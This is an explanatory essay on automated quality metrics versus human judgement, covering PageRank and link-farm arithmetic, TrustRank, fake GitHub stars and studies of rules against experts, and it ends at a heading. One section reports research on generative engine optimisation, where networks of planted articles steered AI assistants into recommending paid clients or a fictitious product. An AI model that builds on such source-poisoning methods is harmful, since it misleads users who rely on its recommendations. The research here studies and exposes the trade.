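# Can automated quality metrics beat human judgement, and what does gaming do to them?

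## The argument that a machine can judge quality better than people

Search engines, employers, academic journals and the companies that build AI systems must all decide which items are good, and they have far more items than anyone can read. Some have people judge the items, while others rank them by a computed score, such as the number of links to a web page or the share of tests that a piece of software passes. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1950s. The question of which works better now also arises for the web, and for AI systems that can write the items as well as score them.

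Quality is the property an assessor wants to know about an item, such as its truth, usefulness or later performance. A metric is a score computed by a fixed procedure and used as a proxy for quality. In human judgement, a person assesses the item by weighing the evidence in their head.

### Doctorow's seven obstacles

Cory Doctorow's *Metacrap* (2001) makes a compact and rude case for metrics. Doctorow, a novelist and technology writer, was attacking a hope then fashionable among web engineers about metadata, which is data about data, such as the title, keywords or price that go with a file or a product. If every maker of washing machines described its models in one agreed format, a shopper's software could query all the makers at once and return an exact list. Doctorow agreed that this would be a utopia and gave seven reasons why it would never arrive.

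He put lying first. Whoever writes a description usually wants something from the reader, such as a sale or a conversion, and a false description takes almost no effort to write. His examples were easy to find online in 2001. A search for almost any common term on AltaVista, a search engine of the time, often returned a pornographic link in the first ten results. Junk mail arrived under subject lines that posed as replies, and press releases ended with long lists of buzzwords. Google (2009) later described a case that fits his argument. Authors could add a "keywords meta tag" to a web page, a line of code that listed the page's topics and that visitors never saw. When search engines ranked pages on their content alone, authors stuffed the tag with irrelevant words, even though they knew their own pages best, and Google stopped counting it.

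Other obstacles involve no dishonesty. People are lazy, and by Doctorow's loose estimate, half the pages on the free hosting service Geocities bore the title "Please title this page". People are also careless, even when it loses them money. He found nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots", whose sellers were losing bids because buyers searched for the correct spelling. People also misjudge their own habits. When the ratings company Nielsen asked sample families to log what they watched, the logs favoured *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street*. Boxes that recorded the channel directly showed, in Doctorow's joking account, a great deal of Jerry Springer.

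Two more obstacles concern the categories. A maker of small, efficient washing machines would put energy use at the top of any official scheme, while a maker of showy ones would put colour there. Reasonable people also disagree about what to call things, even when they have nothing to sell.

The remaining obstacle, "Metrics influence results", counts against his own side. Once an industry agrees on a measure, Doctorow argued, items that score well on it gain an advantage whether or not they are better overall. Comparing chips by clock speed, for example, favoured Intel over Motorola. By his account, MTV gave up music videos because Nielsen could not produce ratings for anything as short as three minutes, so the channel could not show advertisers what the videos were worth. In that case the metric affected what was broadcast without anyone cheating. Doctorow added that good properties often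 trade off against each other, as security does against convenience in software, so whoever picks the measure has a large influence on which product wins. His point is related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Doctorow nonetheless ended by recommending a metric. Google was then ranking pages largely by PageRank, a score based on how many links point to a page and how many point to each of the linking pages. Doctorow called this evidence a "pedigree" and judged it far more reliable than anything authors wrote to get their documents found. The writer David Weinberger, who interviewed him about the essay, explained the difference in a comment on his own blog post, *Berkman-Wired podcast interview series, starting with Cory* (Everything Is Miscellaneous, 2007). He contrasted a library catalogue card that is dog-eared from use with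 a person's answer when asked for five keywords about themselves. Readers wear out the card as a side effect of using it, and they have no reason to fake the wear.

Links are good evidence of quality only while the people who make them are not thinking about the count. Doctorow wrote in July 2025, in Pluralistic's *When Google's slop meets webslop, search stops*, that Google had "lost the spam wars" by the spring of 2024, and that searches for named products gave the worst results of all. Fortune (2024) reported that German researchers had found something similar in searches for product reviews. Pages that ranked higher tended to have poorer text and more affiliate links, which pay a site commission on sales. Google still did better than Bing and DuckDuckGo.

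### What the essay leaves open

Doctorow made a good case that a count of other people's links is better evidence than an author's account of their own page. But nearly everyone in his essay is describing their own goods, files or habits. He doesn't discuss independent testers, such as a laboratory that buys washing machines at retail and runs them until they break. Interested parties describing themselves are about the weakest human judges to compare a metric with, so outperforming them implies little about whether it would outperform a competent expert who has nothing to sell. He also measured nothing, and called Google's guesses "extremely reliable" without saying what he had checked them against.

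PageRank still relied on human judgement, because each link records somebody's decision that a page was worth pointing to. It added up a very large number of these small judgements by rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, explained that the long dispute in psychology between formulas and clinicians is about how to combine data, not where the data come from. Nearly all the numbers that go into a formula have first passed through some person's perception and coding.

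In a 1972 study they summarise, Hillel Einhorn had pathologists examine biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had until then been fatal. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined it themselves. The formula relied on the pathologists' ratings, so the study doesn't show that a machine can read slides better than a doctor.

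It helps to ask separately who supplies the evidence, who combines it, and who gains from the result. Suppose an online shop has a thousand reviews of one blender and wants to put the ten best at the top of the page. It could choose them in four ways, which differ as follows.

| How the shop ranks the reviews | Who supplies the evidence | Who combines it | Can the supplier gain from the ranking? |
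|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer labels their own review "detailed" or "expert" | The reviewer | Nobody; the shop trusts the label | Yes, directly |
| The shop counts "helpful" votes | Other shoppers | A fixed rule | Only if some voters work for a seller |
| An editor reads the reviews and picks ten | The editor, from the text | The editor | Only if a seller pays the editor |
| An editor rates each review on several features and a formula adds the ratings | The editor, from the text | A fixed rule | Only if a seller pays the editor |

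Doctorow compared something like the top row with something like the vote count, whereas Einhorn compared the two kinds of editor. A result from one comparison does not apply to the other.

### Signals, errors and gaming

For the blender reviews, quality might mean how well a review prepares a buyer for owning the machine. The shop cannot observe that directly, so it has to rely on signals. A content signal is evidence from the item itself, such as a review mentioning that the lid leaks or running to four specific paragraphs. A pedigree signal is evidence from who made, endorsed, linked to or cited the item. For example, the shop's records may show that the reviewer bought the blender, or other shoppers may have voted for the review.

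Whoever reads these signals can make two kinds of error, which Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) explain in *Noise* with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds light is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. Averaging many judgements reduces noise but leaves bias in place, because biased judgements all err in the same direction. If an editor grades reviews more harshly before lunch, averaging the grades of five editors on different schedules will mostly cancel the effect. But if every editor assumes long reviews are honest, averaging the grades of even fifty editors won't correct the mistake.

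Gaming means raising a score, or winning a judge's approval, without a matching rise in quality. An experiment with product reviews shows what it can do to content signals. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, studied what made real Amazon reviews look human, then instructed a language model to imitate it, including an average of five mistakes for every ten reviews. They mixed 25 of the fakes with 25 real reviews and asked 288 British adults to tell them apart. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They tended to err by accepting fakes, judging 64.2% of them real, so taking a vote among the participants would probably not have helped much.

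Seven leading language models of early 2025 did no better on the same reviews, with accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. Six of them changed at least some of their answers when the researchers repeated the question, though ChatGPT-o1 did so only rarely. xAI's Grok-3 answered "real" for every review in all three runs, so it caught no fakes despite having no noise. Newer models may well do better, and fifty reviews from one product category make a small test, but a model of any age can be consistent without being accurate. Meng and colleagues concluded that review systems now need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would mean relying on a pedigree signal instead of the wording, much as Doctorow had advised in 2001.

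### Better by what yardstick?

A claim that a metric beats people is meaningless without a standard for comparing them, which can be an outcome or a reference judgement. Meng and colleagues had an unusually clear standard because they knew which reviews they had generated. But it measured authenticity, and a shop that cares about usefulness might want a different standard, since a genuine buyer can write a worthless review. Researchers mostly take their standards from later outcomes, expert consensus or formal verification.

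Later outcomes, where they exist, are the most convincing test of whether a machine judges better than people. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm from the information that American judges have at a bail hearing, then checked the algorithm and the judges against what defendants went on to do. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, recounts the findings in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023). With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

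But outcomes take time to learn, and some are never known. Kahneman and colleagues point out that loan officers wait years to learn how an approved loan turned out and almost never learn what became of an applicant they rejected. Similarly, a defendant held in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so researchers have to estimate what he would have done if released. Sunstein (2022) warns in *Governing by Algorithm* that discrimination may also have affected the outcome an algorithm has to predict. A rearrest, for instance, reflects a decision by the police as well as an act by the defendant.

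Where no outcome is available, researchers often use expert agreement as the standard instead. A metric that is right where the experts are wrong is then marked as wrong. The experts must also have judged independently, as a music experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts shows. They offered 48 unknown songs to about 14,000 visitors to a website. Half the visitors chose without seeing what others had chosen, and their choices served as the measure of quality. The other half were split into eight groups and could see how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. According to Sunstein's account on the Blog of the APA, the same song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on what the earliest visitors happened to pick. The very best songs rarely did very badly and the very worst rarely did very well, but almost any result was possible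 for the rest. So when the members of a panel can see each other's verdicts, their agreement may be weak evidence of quality. Pedigree signals such as links and votes have the same problem, since they can pile up in this way without anyone cheating.

Formal verification leaves little room for opinion. A computer program checks every step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic, or checks that a piece of software meets a written specification. This works only for properties that someone has stated exactly. A proof checker can show that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. For the blender reviews, the nearest equivalent is matching the reviewer's account to an order number, which confirms a purchase but nothing about the review itself.

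### The two positions

Those who favour metrics begin with how badly people agree. Kahneman and colleagues had about 70 professionals at one financial organisation and about 50 at another put a dollar value on identical case files. Executives had expected any two employees to differ by 5% to 10%. The average difference was 48% of the pair's mean valuation at one organisation and 60% at the other, and it was hardly different among staff with five or more years on the job. Some of these valuations must be wrong, whatever the right values are, because two very different figures for the same case cannot both be close to the truth. People are also biased in ways they do not notice. The bail judges gave too much weight to the current charge, and they responded to how well-groomed a defendant looked in his mugshot. Those who know most about an item also often profit from its reputation, a problem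 Doctorow put first. A formula returns the same output for the same input. An auditor who finds a fault in it can correct every future case at once, which nobody can do with a thousand judges. The formula only has to be better than the people who would otherwise decide.

Critics can accept nearly all of that. They object that a consistent score is only as useful as the thing it measures, and that a fixed procedure gives people a fixed target. Once money or rank depends on the score, people learn what raises it, and the errors stop being random. They favour whoever tries hardest to exploit them, who is seldom the person with the best work. Einhorn's formula worked on slides that nobody had reason to doctor, so its success is weak evidence that a formula would work on product reviews, which sellers have strong reasons to manipulate. A person can also notice a trick that the score's designers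 never imagined, or know something local that the database doesn't record. Kahneman and colleagues are enthusiastic about formulas, but they want managers to keep the authority to override them in clear-cut cases. Defenders of metrics reply that people fall for tricks too. In the review experiment, a few planted misspellings and a casual tone helped most of the fakes get past the human readers.

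## Scoring by pedigree: links, and how they were faked

PageRank, the score Doctorow recommended, ignores a page's own text and uses only the links that point to it. Page, Brin and colleagues described the method in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) while they were building Google at Stanford University. Franceschet's *PageRank* (2010) recounts the idea's forerunners. In 1976, for example, Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin ranked academic journals on the principle that a journal is influential if influential journals cite it.

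### How PageRank works

A plain count of links gives a link from Yahoo's home page, which had tens of thousands of links pointing to it in 1998, the same weight as a link from a page nobody reads. PageRank changes the count in two ways. A link is worth more if it comes from a page that itself ranks high. And each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page with three links is worth more than a link from an equally ranked page with three hundred. In symbols:

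R(u) = c × Σ R(v) / N(v)

Here R(u) is the rank of page u, the sum runs over every page v that links to u, N(v) is the number of links on page v, and c is a constant that keeps the total rank of all pages the same.

The definition is circular, because the rank of each page depends on the ranks of other pages. A computer can still calculate the ranks by giving every page a starting rank, then repeatedly passing the ranks along the links until the numbers stop changing. On a set of 322 million real links, this took about 52 rounds.

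Page and colleagues illustrate the result with three pages. Page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links back to A. The ranks settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. At these values, A passes 0.2 to each of B and C, B passes its 0.2 to C, and C passes its 0.4 back to A, so the ranks no longer change. If each page starts with a third, the ranks reach about 0.42, 0.21 and 0.38 after five rounds. A and B have one incoming link each, but A ends up with twice the rank because it receives all of C's rank, while B receives only half of A's.

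The simple formula fails when pages form a closed loop. Suppose two pages link only to each other, and a third page links to one of them. Rank flows into the pair every round but never flows out. Page and colleagues call this a rank sink. They fix it with a rank source, which gives pages a small amount of rank every round regardless of their links.

They explain the remedy with an imaginary "random surfer" who clicks on links at random forever. A page's rank is the share of time that the surfer spends on it. Since a real person would not click around a small loop forever, the imaginary surfer sometimes gets bored and jumps to a page chosen at random. In the usual version, the surfer follows a link with probability 0.85, known as the damping factor, and jumps with probability 0.15. On a web of N pages, the rank of a page is then:

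R(u) = 0.85 × Σ R(v) / N(v) + 0.15 / N

The last term gives every page some rank merely for existing. Page and colleagues called this a "very democratic choice", and link spam depends on it.

### What the inventors tested

Page and colleagues had little evidence that these ranks track quality, and they said a full user study was beyond the scope of their paper. They built a search engine that searched only the titles of 16 million pages and sorted the matches by PageRank. A search for "University" returned a list of leading universities, whereas AltaVista returned a random-looking set of pages containing the word. A user who typed "wolverine", hoping to find an administrative system at the University of Michigan, got Wolverine Access as the first result. Page and colleagues picked these examples themselves and did not count how often AltaVista did better.

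They also reported a more systematic test using a crawler, a program that collects pages for a search engine. Starting from a single address, it had to fetch the most-cited pages on Stanford's web first, using only the links it had already found. It came closer to the ideal order when it chose its next page by PageRank, calculated from those links, than when it chose by the number of links found so far. PageRank therefore predicted citation counts better than partial citation counts did. The likely reason is that a crawler guided by raw counts gets stuck in densely linked clusters, such as the computer science department's pages. PageRank soon gives the university's home page a high score, and the crawler branches out from there. Because the test still judged pages by their number of links, it shows that PageRank is a good estimate of how popular a page is with people who make links, but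 gives little evidence about whether popular pages are good.

People can also link to different pages from the ones they read. Page and colleagues compared PageRank scores with several months of page requests and found that pornographic sites were heavily used but generally ranked low. They believed that people did not want to link to such sites from their own pages. Links partly reflect what people are willing to endorse publicly, as do the Nielsen viewing logs in Doctorow's essay.

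### Two statements about manipulation

Page and colleagues made two statements about manipulation that seem to conflict. Early in their paper, they warned that businesses adapt to whatever search engines reward, so any strategy that "counts replicable features of web pages is prone to manipulation". They noted that a simple program can create huge numbers of pages and so inflate citation counts. But later they called personalised PageRank "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests".

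In personalised PageRank, the bored surfer returns to a chosen page instead of jumping to a random one. Page and colleagues tried this with the home page of John McCarthy, a well-known computer scientist, and pages about computer science rose in the ranking. To rank highly under any such scheme, a page needs a link from an important page or links from many unimportant ones. Page and colleagues thought the worst a business could do was buy links on important sites, which seemed "well under control since it costs money".

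Both statements can be true, because they concern different versions of the score. When the surfer always returns to a chosen page, a new page has no rank until somebody links to it, so a thousand new pages have no rank to pass on. In ordinary PageRank, every new page starts with a little rank. Page and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the surfer jumps only to the front pages of web servers, but they conceded that someone could still "simply create a large number of root level servers" that all pointed at one site.

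The argument about money is also weaker than it looks. A price deters only people who would gain less than that from a high rank, and a shop can earn a lot from being at the top of a popular search.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out in *Link Spam Alliances* how much a spammer could gain by creating pages. They define a spam farm as one target page, which the spammer wants people to find, and a number of boosting pages, which exist only to raise the target's rank.

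On a very large web with damping of 0.85, a farm of 1,000 boosting pages with no links from outside gives its target page about 128 times the average rank. In multiples of that average, each boosting page has a rank of only 0.15, the minimum every page gets, because no page links to it. It passes 85% of that, or 0.1275, to the target. Together the 1,000 pages contribute 127.5, and the target's own 0.15 brings its total to 127.65.

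The spammer does much better if the target links back to the boosting pages. They then receive 85% of the target's rank between them, and return 85% of what they receive. If T is the target's rank:

T = 0.15 + (0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15) + (0.85 × 0.85 × T)

The first two terms add up to 127.65, as before, and the last is 0.7225T. Solving for T gives 127.65 / 0.2775, or 460 times the average. The farm is a leaky rank sink, in which the surfer's random jumps remove 15% of the rank at each step and the rest keeps circulating. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other way of linking these pages gives a single target a higher rank.

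Page and colleagues published a list of the highest-ranked pages of July 1996. A download page for the Netscape browser came first, with 11,589 times the average rank, and Oracle's page came fifteenth, with 3,588 times. A farm of 1,000 pages would not have come close to either. By the same formula, though, about 25,000 boosting pages would have matched Netscape, and most commercial pages only need to outrank the others that match the same search.

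Spammers can also gain by cooperating. Suppose two of them have 1,000 boosting pages each, and their targets link to each other instead of back to the boosting pages. Both targets then rise to 851 times the average. A farm with no links from outside can hold at most one average page's worth of rank for each page in it, so its total rank is limited by how many pages the spammer can create. Clever linking only moves more of that total to the targets. A pedigree score is only as hard to fake as its sources are to create, and web pages are very cheap to create. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the costs of domain registration, hosting and hardware, along with the spammer's time.

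### TrustRank, and the return of the human judge

One fix is to stop giving pages rank merely for existing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a version of PageRank in which the bored surfer always jumps to one of a small set of seed sites that a person has checked. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A new link farm gets no trust from the surfer's jumps, so its thousand boosting pages have none to pass on unless a chain of links leads to the farm from a seed. Trust also decreases with distance from the seeds, because each site divides its trust among its links and damping removes 15% at every step.

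Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They wanted seed sites from which a large part of the web could be reached by following links, so they ran PageRank backwards, scoring sites on their outgoing links instead of their incoming ones. Many spam sites also ranked high on this list, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory, with all its links, onto their own sites. The researchers dropped every site that the major directories did not list, then checked 1,250 of the remaining sites by hand and kept 178. A site had to be free of spam and have an identifiable institution behind it, such as a university, a government body or a company.

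To compare the two scores, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups with equal shares of the total rank. The first group had 86 sites and the second had 665. They drew 50 sites from each group, and Gyöngyi examined all 1,000 by hand. Of these, 748 were usable. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. When the researchers cut the TrustRank list into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Lower down, the gain was small. Of the sample sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample.

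TrustRank reintroduces human judgement by having a person evaluate 1,250 sites, then uses links to extend those verdicts to millions of others. This saves a great deal of labour, since evaluating even 1,250 sites took weeks, but it makes the choice of seed sites very important. More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. A new site gets no trust if no established site links to it, however good it is.

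Spammers can still trick good sites into linking to them. They can post links on an unmoderated message board, or set up a "honey pot", a set of useful pages that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam. The test itself also has a problem, because Gyöngyi, who judged the sample, was one of the method's inventors. He had learned by watching professional spam hunters and tried to be impartial, but nobody outside the team checked his verdicts.

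### Buying and renting old reputations

A spammer whose new site has no standing can exploit the standing of an old one. Google's current spam policies describe several ways to do this. One is to buy an expired domain name and fill the site with new content, and Google's example is casino content on a former elementary school site. Another is to pay an established site to host a page, such as a "best casinos" advertisement on a medical site. The casino pages can then benefit from genuine links that people made to the school or medical site for unrelated reasons.

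Google also forbids buying links to improve rankings, whether with money, services or free products. It allows paid links only if the site marks them as sponsored or as not to be followed. Page and colleagues had expected the price of links to limit this practice, but Google now has to police it.

Google enforces the policies with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. The rule on hosted pages requires a good deal of judgement. Reviewers consider whether a page matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere, but no single factor is decisive. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may then demote or remove the page. Inside the area, it may instead treat that part of the site as separate and let it rank on its own merits, so it loses the benefit of the site's reputation but receives no added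 penalty.

Generative AI has made it cheaper to produce the pages themselves. Google bans "scaled content abuse", which means creating many unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". It allows AI writing that adds something for readers, so the rule depends on a judgement of quality. Researchers outside the company find it easier to estimate how much of the material is AI-written than to judge its quality. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimated that about 16% of the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answers about politics, health and the environment were AI-written. Some of these were on official websites, and the researchers could not tell whether that material was good or bad.

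Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, give a more favourable picture of the summaries that Google shows above its results. They submitted 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in the spring of 2026. The sites cited in the summaries were more credible than the first-page results shown alongside them, although nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear in those results. However, the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims, and this had little to do with the quality of the source.

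### Purchased stars on GitHub

GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, lets any user give a project a star. Developers look at star counts when choosing software, and investors look at them when judging start-ups, though earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. Every account's star counts the same, just as every page starts with the same rank in ordinary PageRank. Merchants control large numbers of accounts and sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100.

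In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that sellers of fake stars can hardly avoid: throwaway accounts that star a single project and then go quiet, and groups of accounts that star the same projects at about the same time. For the second pattern, they flagged groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project got stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days.

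They found about 6 million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. At the peak in July 2024, such projects made up 16.66% of all those that gained at least 50 stars that month. The method cannot prove that anyone bought a particular star, but about 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub by the time the researchers checked, compared with 5% of a random sample. Many had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were disguised malware.

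Fake stars did little for a project's lasting popularity. Only 78 of the flagged projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page for five programming languages, so GitHub's formula for that page probably filters out most fake popularity. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. The same increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more the next month. Careless owners might both buy stars and neglect their projects, so the fake stars may not have caused the later decline.

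A malware seller, however, doesn't need lasting popularity. About 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days. One had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, and its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Hao He and colleagues suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from active users and from developers who use the software. This would make the star count less of a plain tally and more like PageRank or TrustRank.

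### Steering what AI assistants recommend

An AI assistant with web search retrieves a set of pages, passes them to a language model and returns a single answer. Some firms now sell influence over these answers, a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, describes several successful attacks on commercial systems. In one, Nestaas and colleagues raised the rate at which a system recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. But in some of the experiments surveyed, researchers gave the system the manipulated page directly, or a fixed list of ten products to rank. Those results show how a planted page can affect an answer once the assistant has it, but not whether the assistant would have found the page itself.

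Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied the trade in China. They paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a company that did not exist, and noted which accounts posted them. They then searched for those accounts' other clients, which led them to more accounts and more clients. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three content platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Most of the clients sold ordinary goods and services, but some sold health products or financial services, where bad advice can do harm. A typical article ranked the products in a category and put the client at the top.

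The researchers asked nine American and Chinese assistants the shopping questions that these articles target. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, between 4.5% and 20% came from the network. The lower figure counts only articles by known network accounts, while the higher one counts any page that names the client, which includes some honest coverage.

In a second round they asked about 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of their answers, and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without a campaign, so the articles' effect is uncertain. But one case is hard to explain without the articles. Asked to rank makers of road bikes, Baidu's assistant Wenxin described "one king and four queens", a phrase the network had spread, with one of its clients as the king. Of the 98 references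 behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the phrase in their titles.

The accounts had almost no pedigree. They posed as news outlets or experts, but their median follower count on Bilibili, a large video platform that also hosts articles, was nine. Their advantages were probably their numbers and their presence on platforms that the assistants search. In *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Beijing Youth Daily's investigation of the trade, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology similarly said that a model is more likely to present a claim as a consensus when many apparent sources repeat it in a tidy format. China's national consumer-rights broadcast had exposed the business in March 2026 by showing that a vendor could get assistants to recommend a product that did not exist. Three months later, the newspaper found that the trade had continued and that the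 publicity had made it better known.

Attempts to plant material do not always succeed. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers posted on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited an invented concept within a week, but the researchers mostly failed with other topics. The invented concept may have been easier to plant because there were no genuine pages about it.

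Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover AI answers, but added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Tang and colleagues doubt that examining articles one at a time will be enough, because each reads like an ordinary article. They recommend looking at accounts and platforms instead. Accounts in the network often promoted several clients, copied titles from other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. He and colleagues had found GitHub's suspected star sellers in much the same way, by looking for accounts that acted together.

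## Fixed rules against expert judgement

Links, stars and planted articles became unreliable because people profited from high scores. Psychologists have mostly studied a different problem, which is whether a rule or an expert better predicts what a person will do when both have the same facts. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, framed the comparison this way in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Researchers in this field call human judgement "clinical" prediction, even outside a clinic, and they call prediction by any fixed procedure, even a simple tally, "mechanical".

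Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's question was narrow. It applied only where the outcome is one of a few possibilities, such as whether a prisoner breaks parole, and where somebody has recorded the facts in a form that a formula can use. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928 (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, each man had. By Recht's account, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Predictions that a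 man would break parole were right 51% of the time when based on the tally, and 30% and 51% of the time when made by two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep parole were right 86% of the time for the tally and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists, although Grove and Meehl score the psychiatrists slightly ahead here. The margins were small, but the tally produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

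In a 1943 study by T. R. Sarbin, counsellors competed with an equation to predict students' college grades. The equation used two numbers, an aptitude score and a high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus more test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and their own interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons, and by Grove and Meehl's later count the experts had won none of them.

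### What 136 studies found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest review, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

In one version of their analysis, Grove and Meehl counted a method as winning a study if it led by about as much as a forecaster who is right 60% of the time leads one who is right 50% of the time. By that standard the rule won 64 studies, the expert won 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. Grove and Meehl had hoped the eight would point to a field in which experts excel, but they found no subject or type of expert that set those studies apart. They attributed the experts' wins to chance and to the extra facts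 the experts often had. Eight studies are too few to rule out a pattern, but if experts were better across a large area, it should have shown up.

In most of the 136 studies, the expert had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did the formula use more information than the expert had. Experience and professional training made almost no difference to how the experts compared with the formula. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, although they might be expected to interpret that kind of evidence best.

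Nearly half the studies were ties, so it is safer to say that experts seldom beat rules than that rules beat experts. For an institution that pays for the decisions, a tie still favours the rule because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

### Hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) addresses the same question for job applicants and students by combining 25 samples from 17 studies. Each figure below is a correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The stricter estimate allows for the way a formula fits the people it was built on better than it fits new people.

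| What they predicted | Rule | Rule, stricter estimate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues report a gain of more than 50% for job performance, based on comparing 0.44 with 0.28. On the stricter estimate, the gain is about 43%, and the rule's advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes. Some of the samples are also small; the training figures come from only 188 people. Still, the experts did not outperform the rule on any outcome, although they knew the jobs and organisations well and in many cases had more information than the rule used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three applicants in ten loses about a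 quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting people combine the scores in their heads.

### Why a rule does better

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, invented five candidates for a management job and gave each four scores from 1 to 5. One rule adds the scores, and another does the same but counts the ability test and the interview twice.

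| Candidate | Ability test | Conscientiousness | Life history | Interview | Equal weights | Test and interview doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 25 |

Candidate 5 wins under both rules, and changing the weights only swaps candidates 2 and 4. Suppose a manager intends to weight the four scores equally, but candidate 2 interviews so well that he counts her interview three times. Her total rises to 21 and she gets the job. If he had tripled the interview score for everyone, candidate 5 would still have won, by 23 to 21. Applying a questionable weight to one candidate does far more damage than applying it to all of them.

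Kuncel and colleagues report that assessors often weight the same evidence differently for different candidates, and that this inconsistency usually makes their predictions worse. Vivid details also mislead assessors. According to Meijer and colleagues, people make coherent stories out of impressions that have little predictive value, and a chatty, unstructured interview can dilute the useful information in grades or test scores. A formula counts only what its designers included, so an impression such as a firm handshake cannot affect the total if they left it out.

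### A model of the expert

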